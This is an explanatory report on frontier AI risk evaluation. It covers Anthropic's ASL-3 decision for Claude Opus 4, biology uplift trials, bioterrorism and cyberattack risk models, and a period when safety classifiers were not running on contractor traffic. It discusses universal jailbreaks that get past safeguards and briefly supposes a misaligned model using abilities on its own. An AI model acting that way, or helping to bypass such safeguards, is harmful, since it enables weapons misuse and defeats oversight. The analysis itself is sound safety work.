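A model that fails the test is very unlikely to have the ability, but a pass is weak evidence that it does, because most models without the ability also pass. Failure is reassuring only if evaluators elicit the model's abilities well. If their elicitation is so poor that a model with the ability would fail 30 percent of the time, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it only from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

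Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is probably too strong for misuse by amateurs, and they partly allow for this. Evaluators only need to be better than the attackers at getting dangerous help from a model, not to find everything it could ever do. Skilled evaluators with a helpful-only model may well be better at this, but they lose that advantage if attackers steal the weights and can retrain the model themselves. A misaligned model acting on its own might also use abilities that no human had elicited.

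### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it had never applied to a model before. The threshold for these protections covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic's policy included a safety margin, so it could omit the protections only if it concluded that a model was well below the threshold.

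Anthropic had reached that conclusion about its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, but expected later models to come close to the capability threshold. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after that release to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It based this decision partly on test results, but it also wanted to have the safeguards ready before it needed them and to get practice running them.

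Opus 4 then did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on some of the proxy tasks. Some outside experts who probed Opus 4 for dangerous help said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time and kept it under the ordinary protections. The table compares some results from the two models with Anthropic's cut-offs.

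| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out, above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Biological weapons questions | Match or beat experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four LAB-Bench biology tests | Human level on all four | Reached on three | Nearing it on three |

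The test results separate the two models less clearly than Anthropic's decision did. Sonnet 4 was in the middle zone on both long virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rule called for more evaluation. Anthropic described it as below the cut-off for ruling the capability in, but a result below that cut-off does not rule the capability out. Opus 4 fell well short on the weapons questions, and in a trial of weapons planning its uplift of 2.53 times was under the 2.8 times that Anthropic considered acceptable. Anthropic judged that figure uncomfortably close to the limit. It based its decision on an overall judgement that also took into account the experts' impressions and the gap between the two models.

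### What "cannot rule out" means

A developer that says "We cannot rule out the capability" is describing the state of the evidence, not asserting that the model has the capability or even that it probably does. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told TIME about Opus 4: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Anthropic said it might remove the stricter safeguards if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

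The phrase also gives no probability of an attack. Even if Opus 4 had the capability, someone would still have to want to use it, get past the safeguards and succeed in the laboratory. How often a developer has to use the phrase also depends on how good its tests are. A company that ran no tests couldn't rule anything out, while one with an excellent laboratory trial might be able to clear the model that Anthropic could not.

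The phrase is still informative, though. Opus 4 had done well on tasks that Anthropic chose because it expected failure to be reassuring, so the company had lost some of its best evidence of safety. Epoch AI found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, yet considered Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests made the danger plausible. Whether to act on a plausible danger depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Unnecessarily strict safeguards waste money and block some legitimate research, but weak safeguards on a dangerous model could contribute to a catastrophe.

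### Who sets the cut-offs?

Developers set the numerical cut-offs themselves. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and also decides whether a model has reached a threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI at only 25 percent for third-party validation of its risk models, because the company consults outsiders but does not ask them to validate the finished versions.

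The most common basis for a cut-off is human expert performance. Readers can understand it, and a model that scores well below experts on a relevant test is easier to dismiss as a danger. Anthropic's cut-off for the virology test was SecureBio's published expert average.

Other cut-offs are less well justified. Anthropic gave no reason for the 50 and 80 percent limits on its long virology tasks. On the weapons questions, it required a model to match or beat experts more than 80 percent of the time. A model that beats experts on about half the questions, as Opus 4 did, already roughly equals an expert on that test, though the capability threshold concerns help for people with undergraduate degrees. In the weapons-planning trial, the upper cut-off was five times the control group's score. Epoch AI noticed that the control group had scored 25 percent, so a model would apparently need 125 percent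 to reach the cut-off. Anthropic had not said whether scores could exceed 100 percent.

### When a test saturates

A test saturates when models score so highly that it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average on the virology test, so Anthropic no longer treated a score above that average as informative by the time it assessed Opus 4. Epoch AI found the same pattern across most public biology tests, with models mostly scoring below experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

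When a model saturates a test, developers need a harder test or another kind of evidence, because the test may have been too easy all along to show that the capability has arrived. Comparing each model with its predecessor is a poor substitute, since a developer could pass an important threshold without noticing if every model is only slightly better than the last. Anthropic gave this warning about a set of "creative biology" questions, on which Sonnet 3.7 had already scored above the 10 percent that SecureBio expected of human experts. Anthropic therefore declined to treat the questions as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below its next threshold.

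Developers have increasingly relied on judgement. The scaling policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on strict rule-in and rule-out results and more on overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview saturated many of the tests, so Anthropic relied partly on judgement when it concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Most of Anthropic's tests of automated AI research were already saturated in its February risk report, which relied mainly on a small staff survey in that area. METR (2026) agreed that the risk from automated AI research was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would likely have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone, and it expected Anthropic to revise the report's public version.

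### The missing explanation

In June 2025, Stein-Perlman argued that companies' reports mostly failed to support their claims that models lacked dangerous capabilities. The models often scored well, but the companies rarely explained why such scores implied safety or what result would have changed their conclusions.

He used OpenAI's o3 as an example. OpenAI said that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but concluded that o3 had not reached the High threshold. Its report described four biology tests.

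- On long questions about creating a biological threat, the helpful-only o3 scored above 20 percent in every category, and OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation.
- On the virology test, o3 beat the average human score of 40 percent, as did every other model OpenAI tested, including the much older GPT-4o.
- On a harder, open-ended version of ProtocolQA, every version of o3 scored below the experts' consensus answers, at 54 percent. Only a helpful-only version with browsing beat the median expert, at 42 percent.
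- On questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge, o3 beat 80 percent of the individual experts with PhDs but not the experts' consensus.

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on the last three of these tests. That overstates the ProtocolQA result, which OpenAI could have cited as a reason to doubt that o3 was dangerous. But he is right in his main complaint, that OpenAI never said which results would have put o3 over the threshold. It is also hard to see how a reader could tell from these four tests that a model was close to the threshold but still below it.

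Reed and colleagues later found the same omission in the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which specified concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions about capability. Google DeepMind had also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

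### From "it can't" to "it's protected"

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because safeguards would stop people from using that ability. In biology, the leading companies moved from the first argument to the second during 2025. In June, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. Later that year, Stein-Perlman observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their strongest models might substantially help extremists make biological weapons.

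This answered part of his criticism, since the companies no longer had to explain why impressive biology scores were harmless. They now had to show that their classifiers blocked dangerous answers and that thieves couldn't take the weights. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence for their classifiers. He found that Google DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own, and he doubted xAI's claims. He considered most companies' protections against weight theft inadequate or their claims about them hard to believe.

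The effectiveness of safeguards is also hard to measure. Anthropic concentrated on universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences, because its threat model involved long projects with many requests. It paid outsiders to look for such methods. They found a few that might work, which Anthropic said it could fix. As with capability elicitation, their failure to find more is reassuring only if they searched at least as well as a real attacker would.

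A safeguard also has to be running to reduce risk. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that the company's biological weapons classifiers had not run on its contractors' traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. The Next Web reported that this gap covered 133 million chats. Tests of the models' knowledge of biology could not have revealed the gap.

The argument has not changed for every threat. In February 2026, Anthropic relied on classifiers and security controls for known chemical and biological weapons. For novel ones, the only current mitigation it listed was continuing to monitor what its models could do, so its rating of that risk as low still depended on a rule-out claim.

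## Biological and chemical weapons: from expert-level help to mass casualties

The argument from capability to risk is best developed for biological weapons. Researchers have run controlled trials with human volunteers, and one analyst has estimated how many deaths a year a particular trial result would imply. Nuclear and radiological weapons get less attention. Anthropic left them out of its February 2026 risk report because the main obstacle to making them is access to materials, whereas knowledge can greatly speed up work on chemical and biological weapons.

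Anthropic assesses the threat of novices obtaining known weapons separately from that of better-resourced programmes creating new ones. Novices need patient instruction, while an established programme needs something more like collaboration with an outstanding researcher, so analysts may learn little about one threat from a test relevant to the other.

### Novices and known weapons

People with few resources sometimes attempt mass murder. Anthropic's concern is that a model could raise such a person from novice to expert.

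Among biological and chemical threats, Anthropic puts pandemics first. An attacker with a chemical weapon would probably have to carry out many smaller attacks to do comparable damage, and the authorities could detect the campaign before it became a catastrophe. A pathogen that spreads from person to person needs only one successful release. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, so even a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a similar event would mean an expected loss of $16 billion a year in that country alone. Anthropic also thinks that a lack of knowledge and skill, which a model can provide, is a large part of what stops people from making biological weapons.

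This is a good argument for taking a small probability seriously, but it doesn't include an estimate of that probability. Anthropic says that past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare, with limited casualties, and that "preliminary analysis" suggests AI could materially raise the likelihood. The analysis it cites is a model of bioterrorism by Luca Righetti, then at GovAI.

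### Why Anthropic calls the novel threat "inherently uncertain"

Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence community that several states probably maintain active offensive chemical and biological weapons programmes, despite treaties prohibiting them. Motive is therefore easier to explain for states than for lone attackers, but almost everything else is harder to assess because nobody has data on weapons that don't exist.

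In February, Anthropic had not yet worked out in detail which kinds of AI help would matter most to a weapons programme, so it had no firm way to say which test scores were worrying. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a set of creative biology questions, where people with PhDs averaged 0.14. Anthropic treated this as a weak signal because it was unclear how the score related to the threshold. But when PhD-level experts used a model to plan a difficult piece of virology, their plans averaged 5.6 critical failures, and Anthropic had decided beforehand that 1.8 or more would be reassuring. Experts who questioned the model about new weapons found it fast and wide-ranging but poor at telling good ideas from bad ones.

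Anthropic later reworded this threshold, but the kind of evidence stayed much the same. In its review of the company's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 falls below the threshold, MCNAIR notes that most of the case depends on models failing to show strategic judgement and expert-level ideas when people probe them.

The August 2026 risk report gives rough estimates for the novel threat. According to Mowshowitz, it gives each potential actor a 1 to 10 percent chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19, and a finished weapon a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade of being used, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic treats 1 in 50 per decade as a high estimate and mentions figures as low as 1 in 20,000.

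Multiplying the three high values gives 1 in 500 for each actor, and the three low values give 1 in 200,000. With ten actors these become 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000, so Anthropic seems to have assumed about ten. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and nearly all the expected harm comes from the upper part, which is why Mowshowitz objects to treating 1 in 50 as a ceiling.

He also objects that some of the steps are more likely than Anthropic suggests, because Anthropic itself believes that secret programmes exist, and pathogens have escaped by accident. If four of the ten actors were already making a serious attempt, the high estimate would rise from 1 in 50 to about 1 in 12 per decade. But a state with a secret programme may not be trying to make something worse than COVID-19, so the existence of programmes doesn't settle what that first number should be.

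As of February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to cover everything a programme like this might ask. Much of it would look like ordinary research, and blocking it could hold back medicine. Anthropic wasn't sure that any way of making this risk very low would do society more good than harm.

### Planning an attack on paper

Anthropic's best-known uplift trial involved novices and known weapons. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while other participants had both the internet and Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

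The control group scored 25 percent, and participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, give or take 13 points. Anthropic reports this as an uplift of 2.53 times, below its limit of 2.8 times. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant who used Opus 4 made critical failures, meaning errors serious enough to make the plan fail.

The control score was 25 percent, so an uplift of 2.8 times would mean a score of 70 percent. The score with Opus 4 was seven points lower, but the margin of error was nearly twice that gap, so the trial couldn't establish whether the model was above or below the limit.

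The choice of limit is a bigger problem, because Anthropic doesn't explain in the report where 2.8 comes from. Justifying it would require an estimate of how a plan's score relates to its chance of working. A plan that scores 63 percent doesn't have a 63 percent chance of working, and may have almost none if it contains a critical failure. Participants with Claude could therefore score two and a half times as high without being two and a half times as likely to succeed. Justifying the limit would also require estimating how many people might attempt an attack and deciding how much extra risk is tolerable. Without those steps, 2.8 could be much too strict or much too lax.

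Whether a model exceeds a limit stated as a ratio also depends on how well the control group happens to do. If the control group had scored 20 percent instead of 25, the same plans from the Opus 4 group would have counted as a 3.15-fold uplift and exceeded the limit.

The number had little effect in practice, because Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Opus 4 anyway. It couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic now runs these expensive trials only on models below the frontier, to check whether lighter protections are enough. For Opus 4.6, the February report just repeats the Opus 4 result.

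### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do the physical work that a plan calls for. With the non-profit Active Site, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. Half the volunteers had internet access, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Nobody taught them the methods, and they had to work out which materials to use.

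The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did so (6.6 percent), compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. Its designers had expected success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. They calculate that, with so few successes in either group, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

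Other results suggest that AI may help modestly. In cell culture (keeping cells alive outside the body), 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, a step they decided on only after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could slightly hinder success and is unlikely to triple it.

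AI helps novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Models do even better on their own. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The volunteers in the laboratory had access to o3, among other models.

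Hong and colleagues suggest that the test questions partly explain this gap. Experts write them in technical language. Unlike experts, beginners often can't tell when an answer is wrong, and they may not know what to ask next. Some volunteers barely used the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. But those who used AI more did no better at cell culture, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

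Unlike a real attacker, the volunteers didn't have to link the tasks into a single project. The models were also from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

### From a trial result to deaths per year

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works out what a large effect in a later trial would mean for one narrow danger, an epidemic started by a lone attacker or a very small group. His main scenario assumes that a future AI system enables an extra 10 percent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that it helps people write attack plans that a panel of experts would judge satisfactory.

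The model has six inputs:

- the number of people at each level of training, from biologists with laboratory PhDs to people with no science degree
- the share of each group who could make the virus in a laboratory
- the effect of obstacles outside the laboratory, such as the police
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

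Righetti drew on case studies of past bioterrorism, comparisons with other fields where bioterrorism offered no precedent, a forecasting survey and expert interviews. The table gives his central estimates before any new safeguards, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| | Baseline | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People who could carry out the attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
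| Chance of a lone-attacker epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million (0.1 to 10 million) | The same |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

(Multiplying the second row by the third gives larger figures than the fourth, about 3,750 and 26,000 deaths. Righetti simulated the calculation many times with inputs drawn from ranges, and the middle of such a simulation needn't equal the product of the central values.)

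The AI system therefore adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion. If AI or other tools also helped attackers identify new dangerous viruses, the total could reach 50,000 deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, which came to 0.1 percent a year without the AI system and 0.6 percent with it.

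Righetti concludes that such a system would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. That conclusion needs care, because the definition describes the size of a harm, while his $100 billion is an average over many possible years, most of them without an attack. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would meet the definition no matter how unlikely it was.

Since the inputs multiply, a tenfold error in any of them changes the answer about tenfold. The most important input for AI is the share of science graduates who could make the virus, which rises from about 1 percent to 11 percent. At 11 percent, graduates account for well over half of the risk, because there are about 20 million of them and only 150,000 biologists with laboratory PhDs. That share is also the input that a trial can measure.

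The estimate of the share who would try has much weaker support. Righetti puts it at about 0.3 per million each year for the PhD biologists and 0.03 per million for the graduates. In the AI scenario, he doubles the figure for the graduates and for people without science degrees. This is reasonable, since people may be more willing to start something they expect to finish. But no test of a model could confirm the doubling. Without it, the risk in the AI scenario would be 40 to 50 percent lower, based on his rounded inputs.

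The Active Site trial suggests that mid-2025 models were not at this level. Righetti's scenario requires an increase of ten percentage points, and the trial found a decrease of 1.4 points, with a rough 95 percent interval from a 10-point decrease to a 7-point increase. The volunteers' tasks differed from making influenza, but the trial measures something much closer to Righetti's threshold than any written test does.

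### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* covered 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year. That estimate rose to 1.5 percent when the specialists assumed AI had several capabilities, including the ability to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

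The survey's fivefold increase is weaker support for Righetti's sevenfold one than it looks, because the two estimates cover different events. His covers only lone attackers, while the survey's covers any epidemic that people cause. His baseline should therefore be well below the survey's, and it is half as large. The survey's conditions also include a written test, and the laboratory trial has since shown that we may learn little about beginners from such a test.

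In a second survey by the institute, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict that trial's outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters came closest, at 8 and 16 percent, but still expected AI to double the success rate.

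Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent, and 30 of them didn't change their estimate. Perhaps they had never thought that beginners were the main source of the danger. The question also included laboratory accidents, which this trial has no bearing on. The estimates were much closer together in the second round, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then, so conformity may explain some of the agreement.

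Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters about a hypothetical trial in which 25 percent of the AI group succeeded and only 5 percent of the internet group did. The median forecaster said the outbreak risk would then be 0.7 percent instead of 0.3 percent, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the estimated risk. In Righetti's model, risk rises nearly in proportion to the number of capable people, apart from differences in how likely they are to try. An analyst who thinks most of the danger comes from accidents, or from people who are already skilled, should expect an increase closer to the forecasters' estimate.

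### Tacit knowledge, rare intent and a quiet history

Sceptics doubt that any of this is close to happening. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) links the surge in public concern to media reports that often featured the heads of technology companies and think tanks. The sceptics' case has three main parts, none of which depends on who raised the alarm.

One is tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice and hard to put into words. If laboratory work depends on such skill, a chatbot can't pass that skill on. The trial gives this view some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, and Hong and colleagues think that watching someone do a procedure may teach it better than reading about it.

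The same trial is also a problem for sceptics. Cell culture was supposed to be the task that depended most on in-person teaching, yet more than half the internet group managed it without a teacher. The AI group had more trouble with a task that required analysing genetic sequences and choosing materials, where the models often gave wrong answers. A better model won't help beginners who fail because they can't learn hands-on skills from text, but it may help those who fail because the model made a mistake. The most important open question about novices is probably how much of the barrier comes from each cause, and repeating the trial with current models would help answer it.

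Sceptics also point out that hardly anyone wants to start a pandemic, a fact Righetti's estimate already includes. On his central figures, a lone attacker would make and release a virus about once in 130 years at baseline and once in 19 years with the AI system. If intent is ten times rarer than he assumes, the AI scenario gives about 1,400 expected deaths a year instead of 14,000, which many people would still consider a serious risk. A stronger version of the objection is that people who want to kill at random may seldom have the patience for months of laboratory work, even with a good teacher, but nobody has measured how often they do.

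There are signs of interest in misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The news outlet WDBO (2026) reports that unnamed actors tried to use the company's models for research that could have led to biological weapons, and that one request was for help making a virus more harmful. Such a request may come from a legitimate scientist or a curious student, so these cases can't be used to count would-be attackers.

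The last objection is that terrorists have rarely used biological weapons and have never caused a pandemic. But if successful attacks come once in 130 years, there is about a 69 percent chance of seeing none in half a century. Even if a model raised the rate to once in 19 years tomorrow, there would be a 77 percent chance of no successful attack in the next five years. Mowshowitz, who is not a sceptic, also expects a long delay. So few people want to carry out such an attack that one will probably come, if at all, well after the means are available. The historical record is therefore weak evidence that the danger is low. Sceptics can fairly answer that if an estimate is compatible with nearly any record, its numbers must come from judgement, and Righetti accepts that they largely do.

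### Eleven months without classifiers

In February, Anthropic could call the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" without settling these arguments. It said that its stronger models might already meet the capability threshold, and it based its risk assessment of those models on safeguards.

That case starts from Anthropic's expectation that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which is why it worries most about universal jailbreaks. Since May 2025, Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak that worked against its classifiers. It had found some privately and admitted that they took longer to fix than it had hoped. It also let some vetted users work without the classifiers, including up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company. Regular tests checked that the classifiers blocked the same material on Anthropic's own service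 and on two cloud platforms.

Mowshowitz doubts the assumption that short conversations wouldn't be enough, because someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer. Anthropic concedes that it can't be confident in this assumption, and that its safeguards would reduce the risk less if the assumption were wrong.

The classifiers did not run on the contractors' traffic until April 2026, and the regular tests missed that traffic. Anthropic pays these contractors, through outside vendors, to converse with its models and rate the answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers of flagged conversations would have seen nothing wrong. Anthropic says that many vendors couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated kind of attacker, who could probably have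 been hired.

Anthropic then used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during the gap. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which people were deliberately testing the model, and 62 came from neither. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises. They found no clear misuse, but a handful of the conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

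This is good news, but it provides little evidence about how rare attackers are. Even at the highest rate in Righetti's model, 50,000 people chosen at random would include an attacker only about once in 67 years. The worry is about people who weren't chosen at random, because someone who knew of the gap would have had a reason to apply for the job. Anthropic also finds it reassuring that most of the conversations were short, but that depends on the same assumption about time that Mowshowitz questions.

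In its August report, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low", because the earlier assessment had overlooked the contractor platforms. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a quiet retroactive downgrade. The inputs about the models and the attackers had not changed. Opus 4.6 had the same biology capabilities as in February, and no trial had shown that it helped novices more than Anthropic had thought.

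Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap led to any harm. A better reason it gives for the higher rating is that a gap this large, open for this long, makes it more likely that others remain undiscovered.

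## Cyberattacks: predictions that can be checked against observed harm

A forecast about cybercrime can be proved wrong within a year because attacks are common and victims report them, whereas an error in an estimate of the danger from AI-assisted bioterrorism could go unnoticed for decades. In a 2025 UK government survey, 43 percent of businesses, or about 612,000, said they had experienced a security breach or attack in the previous year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses surveys like this one to estimate what attacks cost before criminals made much use of AI.

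Defenders use the same models as attackers. For example, they can use them to detect phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In a study that Jackson and colleagues describe, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97 percent of the phishing emails with no false alarms. A test of a model's ability to carry out attacks therefore measures only part of its effect on security.

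Many moderate attacks can together do as much harm as one extreme attack. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime would cost roughly $500 billion a year without AI. If AI added 40 percent, the additional $200 billion would be on the scale that OpenAI calls severe harm, even if no single attack cost more than a few million dollars. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk would exclude all of this harm because it covers only single incidents.

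### More attackers, cheaper attacks and new targets

AI could let people who previously lacked the skill carry out cyberattacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical ability who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding up to $500,000. AI could also make attacks less work for skilled attackers, so that they attack more often. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Finally, AI could enable attackers who used to settle for easier victims to attack well-defended organisations successfully.

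The first two effects multiply. If there are 50% more groups and each attacks twice as often, the number of attacks triples. Attacks on new targets partly replace attacks on old ones, because a gang that spends a month on a large bank has less time for small firms.

Each pathway should also produce different evidence. Investigators would see unfamiliar groups if AI were creating new attackers, more attempts per group if it were making attacks cheaper, and larger organizations among the victims if it were opening up new targets.

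### Finding a flaw is only one of the costs

A model that discovers an unknown flaw in widely used software has not yet caused any harm. Someone who exploits the flaw still has to keep access to the network, avoid detection, and turn that access into money, stolen secrets or disruption. In the Google DeepMind study *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) divide an attack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's goal. They argue that the main risk from AI is that it could make stages that used to be slow or require rare skill much faster and easier.

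Speeding up one stage of an attack matters more when that stage makes up a larger share of the total work. Suppose a hypothetical attack needs 100 days of skilled work, 40 of them spent looking for a flaw. If AI eliminates those 40 days, the same team can carry out about 1.7 times as many attacks. If the team was going to use a well-known flaw anyway, and finding it would take only 5 days on top of the other 60, eliminating the search allows only about 8 percent more attacks. The effect is much larger when most groups couldn't complete a stage at all without AI, because AI then enables attacks by people who could never have carried one out.

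Rodriguez and colleagues therefore looked for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. They analysed over 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks, studied records of past intrusions, and asked experts to compare the resources required for different stages in historical cases. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 challenges related to those bottlenecks. It solved 11, though today's models do far better. A more lasting finding is that evaluators had concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected other stages. Gemini succeeded on 40 percent of tasks in avoiding detection or attribution, but on only 6 percent of exploitation tasks.

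Rodriguez and colleagues suggest tracking the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks, much as economists track inflation. This would be more informative than a list of test scores, but someone would have to establish how much human work each score replaces. A challenge that a model solves in a minute might take an expert a week, or it might take any competent criminal an hour.

The damage also depends on how quickly people repair flaws. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* explains that a flaw usually becomes public when the developer releases a fix, so attackers can target anyone who has not yet installed the fix. British agencies reported in 2023 that a tenth of devices may still lack a fix four months after its release. If AI helps developers find flaws faster than their customers can update, this defensive use of AI could leave the slowest customers more exposed.

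*A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that the costs may favour attackers. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose P&C Industry's Glass Jaw?* reports a growing view that AI may help defenders more than attackers. Both could be right about different organisations. A large software company can use AI to check its code before release, but a dentist's office relies on someone remembering to update its computers.

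### How a Bayesian network combines the evidence

Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to turn scattered evidence of this kind into a probability. Each node represents something uncertain, such as whether an email gets past a company's filter, and has a set of possible states. An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects how probable each state of the second is.

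Their case study is phishing, with nodes for the quality of AI-written text, the strength of email filters, and whether an employee opens the malicious email. The example below uses only three nodes: whether AI wrote the email, whether the email passes the filter, and whether the employee clicks. The click rates come from an experiment they cite, in which an AI system that researched its targets got 54 percent of them to click, compared with 12 percent for traditional phishing. The other numbers in the example are invented.

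| | AI-written emails | Other emails |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all phishing emails | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of passing the filter | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of a click once delivered | 54% | 12% |

Multiplying down each column and adding the results gives the overall chance that a phishing email gets a click:

P(click) = (0.20 × 0.50 × 0.54) + (0.80 × 0.30 × 0.12) = 0.083, or 8.3 percent

When new evidence changes the estimate at one node, the network recalculates everything that depends on it. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's judgement as equivalent to a certain amount of data. Suppose the 20 percent in the first row is an expert's guess, given the same weight as ten observed emails. Investigators then examine 40 real phishing emails and find that AI wrote 16 of them. The new estimate is (2 + 16) / 50, or 36 percent, and the chance of a click rises to 12 percent. If the company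 then installs a filter that lets through only 10 percent of AI-written emails, the chance falls to about 4 percent, half the original figure, even though the estimated share of phishing emails written by AI is higher.

A network can also work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. With the 36 percent estimate and the old filter, AI would have written about 81 percent of the emails that got a click.

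The inputs may be unreliable even though the arithmetic is sound. Jackson and colleagues warn that security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address, and that a network becomes obsolete unless someone keeps revising both its structure and its numbers. They also accept that no calculation can establish which probability is intolerable, because society must decide that.

### SaferAI's estimates for nine kinds of attack

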